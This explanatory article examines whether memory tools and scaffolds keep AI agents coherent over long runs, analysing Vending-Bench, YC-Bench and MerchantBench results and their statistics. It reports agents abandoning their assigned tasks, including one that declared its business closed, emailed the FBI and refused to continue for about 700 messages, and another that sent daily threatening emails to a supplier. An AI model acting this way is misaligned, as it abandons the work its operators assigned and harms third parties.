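# Do memory tools and scaffolds keep AI agents coherent over long runs? The evidence

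## What are long-run coherence, memory tools and scaffolds, and how can their effect be measured?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action such as sending an email or looking up a price, and reads the result before choosing again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, similarly defines agents as models that use tools on their own in a loop.

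Developers now leave such agents running for long stretches in small shops, simulated businesses, and games of many thousands of moves. Many runs start well, but then the agent forgets an order, repeats one action endlessly, or acts on a false belief. These are failures of coherence, which means that an agent keeps acting towards its assigned goal, consistently with the true state of the task, over a whole run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business to measure coherence.

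The usual response is to change the scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes a run. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and divides it into a system prompt (the standing instructions), sub-agents, skills (routines the agent can reuse) and memory. Changing any of these takes far less work than training a better model, but finding out whether the change helped is harder than it seems.

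### One step, and one supplier order

A hypothetical AI agent orders stock for a shop. On Monday, its context window (the text the model can read at one step) contains its instructions, a list of its tools and the history of the run so far. The model writes a tool call to send an email ordering 60 cans of cola. The program around the model sends the email, adds the call and its result ("sent, delivery expected Thursday") to the history, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing else carries over from step to step, so the agent's only record of Monday's order is those few lines of text.

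A lot of other text soon joins those lines in the context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for developers who use Claude, describes a run in which an agent read eight documents and made two notes. At the end, the window held 335,279 tokens (words or parts of words), 96% of them from the documents. The model had room for a million tokens. By the tutorial's calculation, a limit of 200,000 would have ended the run after the third step, because the service would have refused the next request. Models also recall details less accurately as the text grows, even before the window is full, which Anthropic calls context rot.

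So the program has to remove some text. Truncation drops the oldest text once the history exceeds a set limit. In most of the Vending-Bench experiments, the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens. If Monday's email has been dropped by Wednesday, nothing in the window shows that text is missing, so the agent finds nine cans left and no sign of an order, and buys another 60.

Compaction replaces the older history with a summary, which the model usually writes. The order may now appear only as "cola on its way", without the quantity or the day. In one of He's runs, a summary of 2,783 tokens kept all three main facts He checked for and none of three details from appendix tables. This is only one run, and the three misses are firmer evidence than the three hits, because the check searched for strings as short as "18" and "60", which could appear by chance. The timing of compaction also matters.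 Some programs compact when the window is nearly full, and others do so at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a fixed-interval summary that ran in the middle of a search and erased four facts the agent had already verified. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors of this kind can't be detected from the compacted text alone, so the agent has no way to notice them.

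A less drastic method clears old tool results but keeps the record of each call. It would keep the cola email, which is part of a call, and clear the supplier's replies, which the agent could open again.

### What each addition is for

A memory tool lets the agent write, read and delete text outside its context window. The simplest is a scratchpad, a page of free text that suits plans and running totals. A key-value store files each fact under a label, which the agent must use to retrieve it. For example, looking up "cola_order" returns "60 cans, due Thursday". This suits facts that must stay exact, such as account numbers and dates.

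A vector database finds saved texts by meaning, without labels. For each saved text, the program computes an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It also computes an embedding for the agent's query and ranks the saved texts by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A search for "drinks we are waiting for" can then find the cola order even though the two share no words.

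These stores all address forgetting, but they work only if the agent writes the order down, later looks for it, and retrieves the right entry. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) identifies retrieval as the bottleneck, because an agent can read only a few thousand tokens from a store, even if the store is unlimited. Stores also preserve mistakes. If the agent notes "cola delivered" on Thursday morning but the van doesn't come until the afternoon, the false note can remain after the evidence that would have corrected it is gone.

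A sub-agent is a second model instance that gets a narrow task from the main agent and starts with an empty context window. It may read tens of thousands of tokens but, according to Anthropic, often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent's window therefore fills more slowly, and Monday's order stays readable for longer. However, the main agent receives only what the summary contains.

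Other additions are meant to improve the agent's judgement. A manager agent sets goals for the shop agent and approves or refuses its requests, such as a discount that would take a price below cost. Developers add a manager to prevent poor decisions and drift from the goal, which could still occur in an agent with perfect recall. A required procedure is a check the agent must make before it acts, such as counting the storeroom before it records a delivery. Developers use it to stop the agent from acting on unchecked beliefs. They can put the procedure in the prompt, where the model may still skip it, or build it into the tool so that the action fails without the check. Accounts of agents often describe both as "adding a process", though they are quite different interventions.

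### Breakdown, and three ways to measure around it

Breakdown is the point after which an agent stops making progress and either does not recover within the run or recovers only after a very long stall. An agent running a shop has broken down if it closes the shop because of a false belief that it is bankrupt and then refuses to reopen, but not if it just orders cola twice by mistake.

A scaffold change produces delay if the same model on the same task breaks down later or in fewer runs. It produces displacement if one kind of failure becomes less common but another becomes more common, cancelling some or all of the gain.

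Time to breakdown measures long-run coherence most directly. Backlund and Petersson report the day on which sales stop, but they rank models by net worth at the end of the run, which can give a very different result. GPT-4o mini kept selling for 71 days on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro for only 35, yet their mean final net worths were $582 and $594. GPT-4o mini priced its goods too low. An agent that trades for months at thin margins can finish with about as much as one that stops early and keeps its starting cash.

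Efficiency in reaching milestones is a separate measure. Karten and colleagues count the button presses an agent needs to reach each milestone in a Pokémon game, and track the cost of running the model. On Pokémon Emerald, with the strongest Gemini model they tested, an agent that edited its scaffold as it played reached all the milestones for a median of $130, while an agent with a bare scaffold reached 98% of them for $215. This large saving is very weak evidence about breakdown, because the agent with the bare scaffold had hardly broken down.

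### A worked example

In this invented example, two independent causes can end a shop agent's run, each with a 1% chance a day. The agent can lose track of its orders (cause A) or act on a false belief about its stock (cause B). It gets through a day with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the daily chance of breakdown is 1.99%. If the daily chance p is constant, the mean run lasts 1/p days, which here is 1/0.0199, or about 50 days.

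If a memory tool removes cause A completely, the mean run rises from 50 days to 1/0.01 = 100 days. But the agent might trust its notes and count the storeroom less often, raising cause B to 2% a day. The mean run would then be 1/0.02 = 50 days, the same as without the tool, even though the tool worked as its developer intended.

| Case | Daily chance of A | Daily chance of B | Mean run (days) | Breakdowns from B in 100 runs | Breakdowns from B per 100 days of running |
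|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory tool | 1% | 1% | about 50 | about 50 | 1 |
| Delay | 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Partial displacement | 0 | 1.5% | about 67 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Full displacement | 0 | 2% | 50 | 100 | 2 |

The last two columns are needed because raw counts mislead. Every run ends eventually, so with cause A gone, cause B ends all hundred runs instead of fifty, whether or not it has become any more likely. A tester who saw breakdowns from false beliefs double might report displacement when the tool had produced a pure delay. Only the rate per day of running distinguishes the two.

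The example also assumes a constant daily chance of breakdown, which is open to dispute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the research organisation METR's results on tasks of different lengths roughly fit a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. At a constant rate, an agent has a half-life, so if it completes a day's work half the time, it completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord later concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curve of success against task length cannot support that conclusion either. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant failure rate, the average rate across tasks appears to fall. Even rates that rise within each task can produce the same curve.

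Researchers can tell these cases apart by repeating the same task, but only under assumptions that Zhao could not verify in METR's data. Pooling shop runs from several models creates the same problem. The fragile agents stop early and only the sturdier ones remain, so the risk of failure appears to fall with experience.

### Why before-and-after stories mislead

Much of what people believe about scaffolds comes from stories in which an agent failed, its developer added notes and a manager agent, and the agent was doing well some months later. Over those months the developer may also have switched to a newer model, rewritten the prompt and added tools, while customers learned how to trick the agent, so it is hard to tell how much the scaffold helped. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop, is one such story.

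Models and scaffolds often change together. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its more advanced models. Someone comparing the old product with the new one could attribute gains to the shorter prompt that actually came from the better model.

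People also sometimes repair the scaffold during a run. In the Gemini Plays Pokémon project, which Karten and colleagues also describe, humans watched the game and rewrote parts of the scaffold when the agent got stuck. The completed games show that the model, scaffold and human repairs together were enough to finish the games, but not how much each contributed.

Luck can also look like improvement. Developers tend to step in after a bad run, when the next run would usually be better anyway. If the invented shop agent breaks down on day 10, its next run will last longer 82% of the time even if nothing changes.

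### What a sound test needs

To measure one component's effect, testers run the same model with and without it, which is called an ablation. *REMORY* (2026) does this by freezing a model's weights and comparing its results with and without a trained memory component that supplements the compaction summary. Both runs also need the same budget. Vending-Bench stops a run after 2,000 messages instead of a fixed number of days, so an agent that uses many of its messages for notes may get fewer days to sell anything.

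Measuring the effect also takes more runs than researchers usually do. Backlund and Petersson ran each setup five times, and Karten and colleagues used at least three runs per condition. If the chance of breakdown is the same every day, the standard deviation of run lengths is about equal to their mean. In the invented shop, where the memory tool doubles the mean run length, five runs with the tool and five without would give a standard error of about 50 days for the difference, which is as large as the true gain. About twenty runs on each side would cut the standard error to half the gain. Even that number assumes the runs are independent, and Zhao warns that runs launched together may share infrastructure and so fail together.

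Some runs will reach the end of the test without breaking down, which can distort the average run length. Suppose every run in the invented shop stops at day 60. The average observed length is then about 35 days without the tool and 45 with it, so a doubling looks like a gain of less than a third. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how long agents go before making a claim that ends the episode, handles this with the standard method from medical statistics. It treats unfinished runs as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened, and plots a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs still going at each step. In the shop, that share at day 60 would be 30% without the tool and 55% with it.

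Finally, the tester has to count every kind of failure, including those the new component was never supposed to affect, and divide each count by the number of days the agent ran. Choosing the categories before reading the logs helps, because a developer who has just built a memory tool will look for forgotten orders, and will find none if other failures have completely replaced them.

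## Did memory tools prevent breakdown in the first vending-machine simulation?

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. They gave every agent memory tools, but every model they tested still had runs that went badly wrong. They concluded that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". If so, better memory tools would have done little for these agents. The models are long out of date, and Backlund says in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that current ones always survive the full year in the successor, Vending-Bench 2. The reasoning behind the 2025 conclusion still matters, but part of it doesn't hold up.

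### The simulated business

An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, emails them an order with a delivery address and an account number to charge, and waits a few days for the goods. A sub-agent stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash, which a real machine would need a human to do. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather and the day of the week.

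Backlund and Petersson gave the agent a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database to make up for text lost from its 30,000-token context window. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and one tool skips to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

The table gives their main results. Net worth is cash plus unsold stock at wholesale price, and the last column is the number of days from when the history filled up to when sales stopped.

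| Model | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Sales stop (mean day) | History full (mean day) | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| One human | $844.05 | $844.05 | still selling on day 67 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 57 | +14 |
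| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 111 | −86 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best by a wide margin, but only three of its five runs ended above the starting $500, and at least one sold nothing. Its worst result, $476, is the starting amount minus twelve daily fees. On average, its sales stopped on day 102, about four-fifths of the way through the run.

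In its best run, Sonnet tracked how many units of each product were left, worked out average daily sales, and noticed that weekends were busier. But it kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, even though it already had stock in storage. This mistake didn't show in its score, because unsold stock counts towards net worth.

The human baseline comes from one person, who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task. That person was still selling at the end, which no model managed on average. But a single clean run is very weak evidence of reliability, since even someone who failed 95% of the time would have a clean run one time in twenty. The human told Backlund and Petersson that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible but a guess. Final net worth is also hard to compare fairly, because the human's run covered 67 days and Sonnet's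 runs averaged roughly 124.

### How a late delivery ends a business

Most of the breakdowns that Backlund and Petersson describe start the same way. The agent orders goods, and the supplier's confirmation email gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived, though they may not come until later, and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine. The sub-agent reports an error because the goods aren't in storage yet.

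The agent could still recover by waiting for the email that announces the delivery or by checking the storage again in the afternoon. Instead, it invents an explanation for the error and tries to solve a problem that doesn't exist.

Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, went this way. The agent also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing down. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent treated the fee as theft and emailed the FBI. For nearly 700 messages after that, it answered every automatic reminder to continue by insisting that the business no longer existed, with most of its money unspent.

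Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could resolve the missing delivery. Later it began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it had only a few dollars left when it had about half its starting balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then sent a threatening email every day and cut the deadline for a refund from thirty days to one second.

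Removing the daily fee doesn't seem to prevent breakdown, though the fee did make Sonnet's run stranger. When Backlund and Petersson set the fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't rise. The agent appeared to get stuck in a different loop, repeatedly skipping to the next day without doing any work.

### Would a note have helped?

The agent's belief was false from the start, so a note would only have preserved the error, like the "cola delivered" note in the earlier example. Reading the note a week later would have reinforced the agent's belief that someone had lost or stolen its stock.

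Forgetting probably didn't cause the mistake either. The confirmation email was only a few days old when the agent misread it. Every model took at least nine days on average to fill its 30,000 tokens, and most took more than a month, so the agent should still have been able to see the email.

A different sort of note might have worked. After making the mistake once, an agent could have written "goods arrive in the afternoon, wait for the delivery email" and read this before each restock. That would have kept it from repeating the mistake, but only if it had first worked out what went wrong, and in most of the failed runs the agent never did.

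One run did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email in its inbox and noticed its date was after the failed attempt to restock. It concluded that the goods had since arrived, asked the sub-agent to try again, and made some sales.

The inbox is a kind of external memory, so in a sense external memory did help this agent recover. But the simulation had filled the inbox, so its contents didn't depend on what the agent believed at the time. The email had also been there all along, but the agent had no reason to look at it again, and no memory tool supplies that reason by itself.

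Backlund and Petersson do list forgotten orders among the ways that runs derailed, and a note could have prevented those. However, none of the runs they describe in detail failed because of a forgotten order, and they don't count failures by type. Without knowing how often forgotten orders derailed runs, we can't put an upper limit on how much a memory tool could have helped in Vending-Bench.

### What the agents did with their memory tools

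Sonnet wrote in its scratchpad every day, recording what it had sold, what it had in stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never read these notes back. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund says the agents usually added notes without retrieving them, and that he wasn't impressed with how they used the key-value store or the vector database. The human used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, details that someone will need again and can't reconstruct.

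Notes can be useful even if the agent never rereads them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped Sonnet to reason, just as models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. A simpler possibility is that notes help because their text is part of the tool call, so it stays in the history until truncation removes it. If an agent writes down its stock levels every evening, they will be in its most recent text the next morning, even if it never opens the scratchpad. The note then works as a small summary inside the context window, and the scratchpad's storage contributes nothing.

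Whatever benefit the memory tools gave, they didn't prevent breakdown on their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its tools much as Sonnet did, and also relied heavily on the scratchpad, but it sold only 23 items on average, against Sonnet's 1,560, and its sales stopped on day 8.

In the study's closest thing to a memory experiment, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history in view. The agents that could see more did worse, and there was no significant difference in how much the agents used their memory tools. If the tools had been making up for lost history, the agents with only 10,000 tokens should have used them most.

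This result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4o mini's performance varied widely between runs. With the standard 30,000 tokens of history, two of its five runs made money and the other three failed early. If the length of the history made no difference and every run had a 40% chance of success, two sets of five runs would still differ by two or more successes about a third of the time.

The result has a plausible explanation, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model kept executing a simple repetitive task correctly for longer when it saw fewer of its recent turns. The paper's explanation is that models become more likely to make errors when they can see their own earlier ones. A shorter window holds fewer of the failed restocks and angry emails that fill a stuck vending agent's history. It also holds fewer copies of the automatic reminder to continue the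 mission, and Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this reminder might be one reason the agents failed.

That explanation only partly fits a shop. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* recommends a short fixed window only for tasks in which nothing depends on distant events, but a shop depends on orders and suppliers from days or weeks ago. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the same experiments, adds that the effect disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason this way, so the result may not hold for reasoning models such as o3-mini, which Backlund and Petersson tested only with the standard history.

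The study also included no agent without the memory tools, so it can't show what the tools contributed. A useful experiment would have needed three versions of the same agent: one with all the tools, one with none, and one that could write notes but not read them. If the write-only agent had done as well as the fully equipped one, and both had beaten the agent with no tools, the benefit would have come from the writing. If all three had done equally well, the tools would have had no benefit.

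Similar comparisons on other tasks have produced very different results. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested an agent that played games while a program kept a complete log for it to search. Removing the agent's tools for writing and editing notes lowered its score of 41.2% by only 2.9 points. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a much larger effect on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several sessions and depend on one another. When testers replaced an agent's active memory with a long context window alone, the share of tasks it completed fell from over 80% to about 45%. A vending business resembles both cases, because the inbox and inventory tool preserve much of what the agent needs, as a log does, but the agent must write down other things, such as why it chose a supplier.

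There is some evidence that better models avoided the breakdowns that memory tools hadn't prevented. Andon Labs later ran newer models on Vending-Bench, and Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 had made a profit in all five of their runs, without the spectacular failures of the older models. He said that he and Backlund hadn't adjusted the scaffold to improve performance. Backlund said in the same conversation that models still didn't know how to use a scratchpad properly. So reliability seems to have improved a good deal while the use of notes remained poor. However, these are recollections of a few runs, and a model that fails 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through five runs in a row.

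### Does breakdown follow from a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested the idea that agents fail because their input grows too long. In their detailed analysis, they conclude only that growing input can't be the sole explanation, but in the abstract they suggest that memory limits aren't the cause at all. The Decoder repeated the stronger claim in *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia*, reporting that the problems occur regardless of the size of the context window, even though the agents with longer histories had done worse.

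Part of the paper's evidence is the correlation, across the nine models, between the average day the history reached 30,000 tokens and the average day sales stopped. By the paper's reasoning, if a full history caused breakdown, models whose histories filled later should also have stopped selling later. The Pearson correlation was only 0.167, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

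One model is responsible for most of that low figure. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its history until day 111, later than any other model by almost two months. Its mean and minimum net worth are identical to the cent, and so are its mean and minimum sales, which suggests that the figures come from a single run and not from five. The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

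where x is the day on which sales stop and y is the day on which the history fills. With all nine models this is 1,198 / √(8,500 × 6,071), or 0.167. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it is 2,993 / √(7,752 × 1,762), or 0.81. Dropping Gemini 1.5 Flash as well, which filled its history earliest, gives 0.84.

Removing a data point because it doesn't fit a pattern is risky, but there is a separate reason to distrust this one. An agent that has stopped pursuing its task writes very little, so its history fills slowly. Gemini 2.0 Pro had stopped selling almost three months before its history filled, so the late date may well be a result of its breakdown. The original correlation of 0.167 was also not strong evidence that the two dates are unrelated, because with only nine points the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75.

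The higher figure doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdown either. Both dates are measured in simulated days, and models go through those days at very different speeds. An agent that often skips to the next morning writes less text per day, so its history fills later. It also reaches later dates before it runs out of messages, so it can make sales later. In an extreme case, Grok 4's best runs covered perhaps three times as many days because it had learned to wait, according to Petersson. Differences in pace could produce a correlation of 0.81 even if the history had no effect. Counting messages instead of days would remove much of this problem.

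Backlund and Petersson's better argument is that Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average after its history reached 30,000 tokens, the point at which the input stops growing. If growing input had broken the agent, it should have failed while the input was growing. This is a good argument against that explanation, at least for Sonnet and for o3-mini, which kept going for 34 days. It is much weaker for the other models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped about two weeks after their histories filled, three of the Gemini models stopped within a week, and Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped before theirs filled. The paper's statement that models "generally stagnate well after their memory is full" fits at most four of the nine.

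The argument also leaves out forgetting, the problem the memory tools were supposed to solve. Truncation removes nothing until the history is full, so an agent that fails because it has lost old text can only fail after that point, possibly long after, when it first needs something that is gone. Sonnet's 51 days are what one would expect in that case. If it produced text at a steady rate, by day 102 its history no longer held anything from its first 51 days, including its early correspondence with suppliers. The facts might have been in the scratchpad, but Sonnet never read it.

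So the timing counts against growing input as an explanation for Sonnet's late failures, but forgetting remains possible. For early failures, the timing counts against forgetting, and growing input remains possible. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, on average, weeks before its history was full, so truncation is very unlikely to have been the reason. Forgetting also doesn't fit the misread deliveries, since the emails that would have corrected them were recent.

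Backlund no longer seems to hold the view stated in the paper's abstract. He told Latent Space that almost the main takeaway from the first Vending-Bench was that very full context windows crashed the models, which he attributed to AI companies not yet training models for long contexts. His explanation fits the history-length test better than the published conclusion does, though it's hard to reconcile with Sonnet's 51 days of successful trading on a full window. Settling the matter would require the logs of individual runs, rather than averages over five, to check whether the fact each agent got wrong was still among its last 30,000 tokens when it made the mistake.

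## Do agents that take notes last longer in the newer business simulations?

Agents that take notes last longer in some of the newer business simulations. In YC-Bench, a simulated startup, models that took more notes went bankrupt less often. But this doesn't show that the notes prevented bankruptcy, because stronger models may also write more and better notes. Every agent in the simulations below had some form of memory, and none of the results come from removing it.

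### Vending-Bench 2

In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, suppliers can be adversarial, deliveries can be late, and the main score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, adds that the agent has notes and reminders, and that the program trims the history at 69,000 tokens. That is more than twice the usual limit in the first simulation, but the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, so the trimmed history holds about a thousandth of what it has written.

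Backlund's claim that current models always survive the year fits the trend in scores. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Andon Labs showed a chart with models as recent as Claude Fable 5, on a scale up to $10,000. The trend lines rise by about $799 a month for the best Western models and $1,047 for the best Chinese models. The chart leaves out unprofitable models, so it can't show how many still fail.

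An agent can also survive the year after it has stopped selling. If it made $8,000 by the middle of the year and then sold nothing more, the $2 daily fee would cost it only $366 by the end, and its score, which is its money on day 365, would still look like a success. To know whether current models stop selling, we would need the day of each run's last sale.

If breakdown has faded, better models are the most likely reason, as they seem to have been in the original simulation. The agent still has places to write things down, much as before, and it loses far more text over a run than the 2025 agents did. But a better model could last longer because it uses its notes better or because it needs them less, for example if it waits for the delivery email before restocking. We can't tell which from the scores.

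Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents each run one vending machine and compete for sales. A rival's price cut can reduce the sales of even a coherent agent, so Arena scores measure coherence less reliably than single-agent scores.

### Notes that are always in view

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a startup for a simulated year. The startup begins with $200,000 and eight employees, and the agent accepts tasks from clients and assigns staff to them. Each completed task raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. About a third of the clients are adversarial. Their tasks pay well, but once the agent accepts one, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent has to identify these clients from its failures. The run ends early if the company's funds fall below zero.

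The model sees only the last 20 turns of its history, but the program puts the scratchpad into the system prompt at every turn, so the agent's notes stay in view until it overwrites them. This means an agent can't leave its notes unread the way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the first Vending-Bench.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table lists the models by average final funds, highest first.

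| Model | Scratchpad writes per 100 turns | Commands per turn | Bankrupt runs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 1.41 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 | 2.16 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.01 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.7 | 1.00 | 2 |
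| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 1.06 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.0 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2 |

The four models that wrote to the scratchpad more than once per hundred turns went bankrupt in 2 of 12 runs, while the other eight went bankrupt in 12 of 24. The top three models, which each averaged more than $1 million, are among those four. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success.

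Notes could have helped by keeping a record of which clients to avoid. Opus rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had listed the adversarial clients by about turn 25, just as its earliest failures were dropping out of the 20-turn window. The top three models accepted tasks from adversarial clients at a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the model never named a client to avoid in its scratchpad.

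However, the agent can also get this information by running a command that lists its successes and failures with each client, although He and colleagues describe the scratchpad as its only way to retain information across truncation. An agent with no scratchpad could check that list before accepting anything. The scratchpad mainly preserves the agent's conclusion, so the agent doesn't have to review the evidence again.

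Some agents wrote good notes and failed anyway. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether a task could be finished in time, and a rule to take one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it averaged about seven at once. The rule was in its prompt throughout, so it can't have failed because it forgot the rule or didn't look it up. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it was running out of money, but with six days of funds left, it accepted a task from a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully.

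Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 tasks from adversarial clients and failed all of them, but it completed enough other work to average $394,000 and never went bankrupt.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to identify adversarial clients. This figure is hard to interpret, because 6 of the 14 bankruptcies would be 43% and 7 would be 50%. Their detailed breakdown counts missed deadlines, so the 47% may be a share of failed tasks. Most models also missed many deadlines because they assigned employees who were too slow for the task or already working on other tasks. The agent could look up all the numbers it needed to avoid this, so a notebook would have added little.

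### Why the link doesn't show that notes help

The successful models did more of everything, including writing notes. The rank correlation with final funds is 0.66 for scratchpad writes and 0.57 for commands per turn, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. With only 12 models, there is no real difference between these figures. Among the nine models below the top three, the correlation between notes and funds falls to 0.33.

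Even if notes have no effect, note-takers can go bankrupt much less often than other models if stronger models are more likely to take notes. Suppose there are ten strong models, which go bankrupt in 10% of runs, and ten weak ones, which go bankrupt in 55%, with or without notes. Nine of the strong models take notes, but only two of the weak ones do. The 11 note-takers then go bankrupt in (9 × 10% + 2 × 55%) / 11 = 18% of runs, and the nine others in (10% + 8 × 55%) / 9 = 50%. The actual rates in YC-Bench were 17% and 50%.

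Comparing runs of the same model would remove this problem, but the state of the business would still affect the rate of note-taking. An agent whose company is growing has more worth recording. An agent that writes most of its rules in the first few weeks and then goes bankrupt will also show a high rate, because the run ended before the quiet months could lower the average. The first effect makes note-taking look more helpful than it is, the second makes it look less helpful, and nobody knows which is larger.

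He and colleagues did vary how many turns the model could see, testing four models at 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns with the scratchpad left in place. Three of the four did best at 30. GPT-5.4 Mini, which wrote almost no notes, improved by 123% over its result at 20 turns. GPT-5.4, which wrote the most, did best at 20. We'd expect this if notes replace lost history, because an agent with good notes would gain little from seeing more of its past.

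But that explanation doesn't account for why all four models got worse once the history grew beyond their best length. He and colleagues explain GPT-5.4's decline differently. They say that with 30 turns in view, it issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to combine the steps of starting a task, which cut the rate at which it got through tasks by over 60%. Each setting was also run only three times. Like the 2025 test with GPT-4o mini, this experiment suggests that more history can hurt, but it doesn't measure how much the notes helped.

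### The same models in two scaffolds

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real test in *MerchantBench* by running the same eight models in two scaffolds. The agent manages an online shop for 365 simulated days, using 26 tools and a catalogue of 98,843 real products. It can act every 12 simulated hours, or 730 times over the year. The shop pays a supplier for each item as soon as a customer orders it, but the customer's payment and any refund or bad review come days later.

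Shi and colleagues divide coherence into two parts. Operational coherence means that the agent keeps running the shop, and strategic coherence means that its actions still serve the goal and change with the evidence. They judge strategic coherence mostly from records of what the agents did. They measure operational coherence with the Sustained Window Rate. For every 30-day stretch of the year, they calculate the share of the agent's 60 chances to act in which it used at least one shop tool, and they report the lowest share.

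Three people with no online selling experience scored 100% and finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The agents scored between 10.6% and 99.4%, and the best combination of model and scaffold finished with 27.3% as much money as the humans.

Some agents did break down. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, although it could still have taken useful actions. It then did nothing to the shop in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up on its vending machine in much the same way.

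The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop with only the shop's tools, which include a memory document that the agent can read and replace. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, the program prompts the agent to save anything important, then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. The second, Hermes, is an open-source agent with its own memory, compaction, code execution, to-do list and sub-agents. It also writes and revises its own skills from experience.

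Agents finished with 53.3% more money on average under Hermes, and seven of the eight models did better. Much of the gain came from Qwen3.7-Max, which nearly tripled its result, though its three Hermes runs varied widely. Without that model, the average gain is about 36%.

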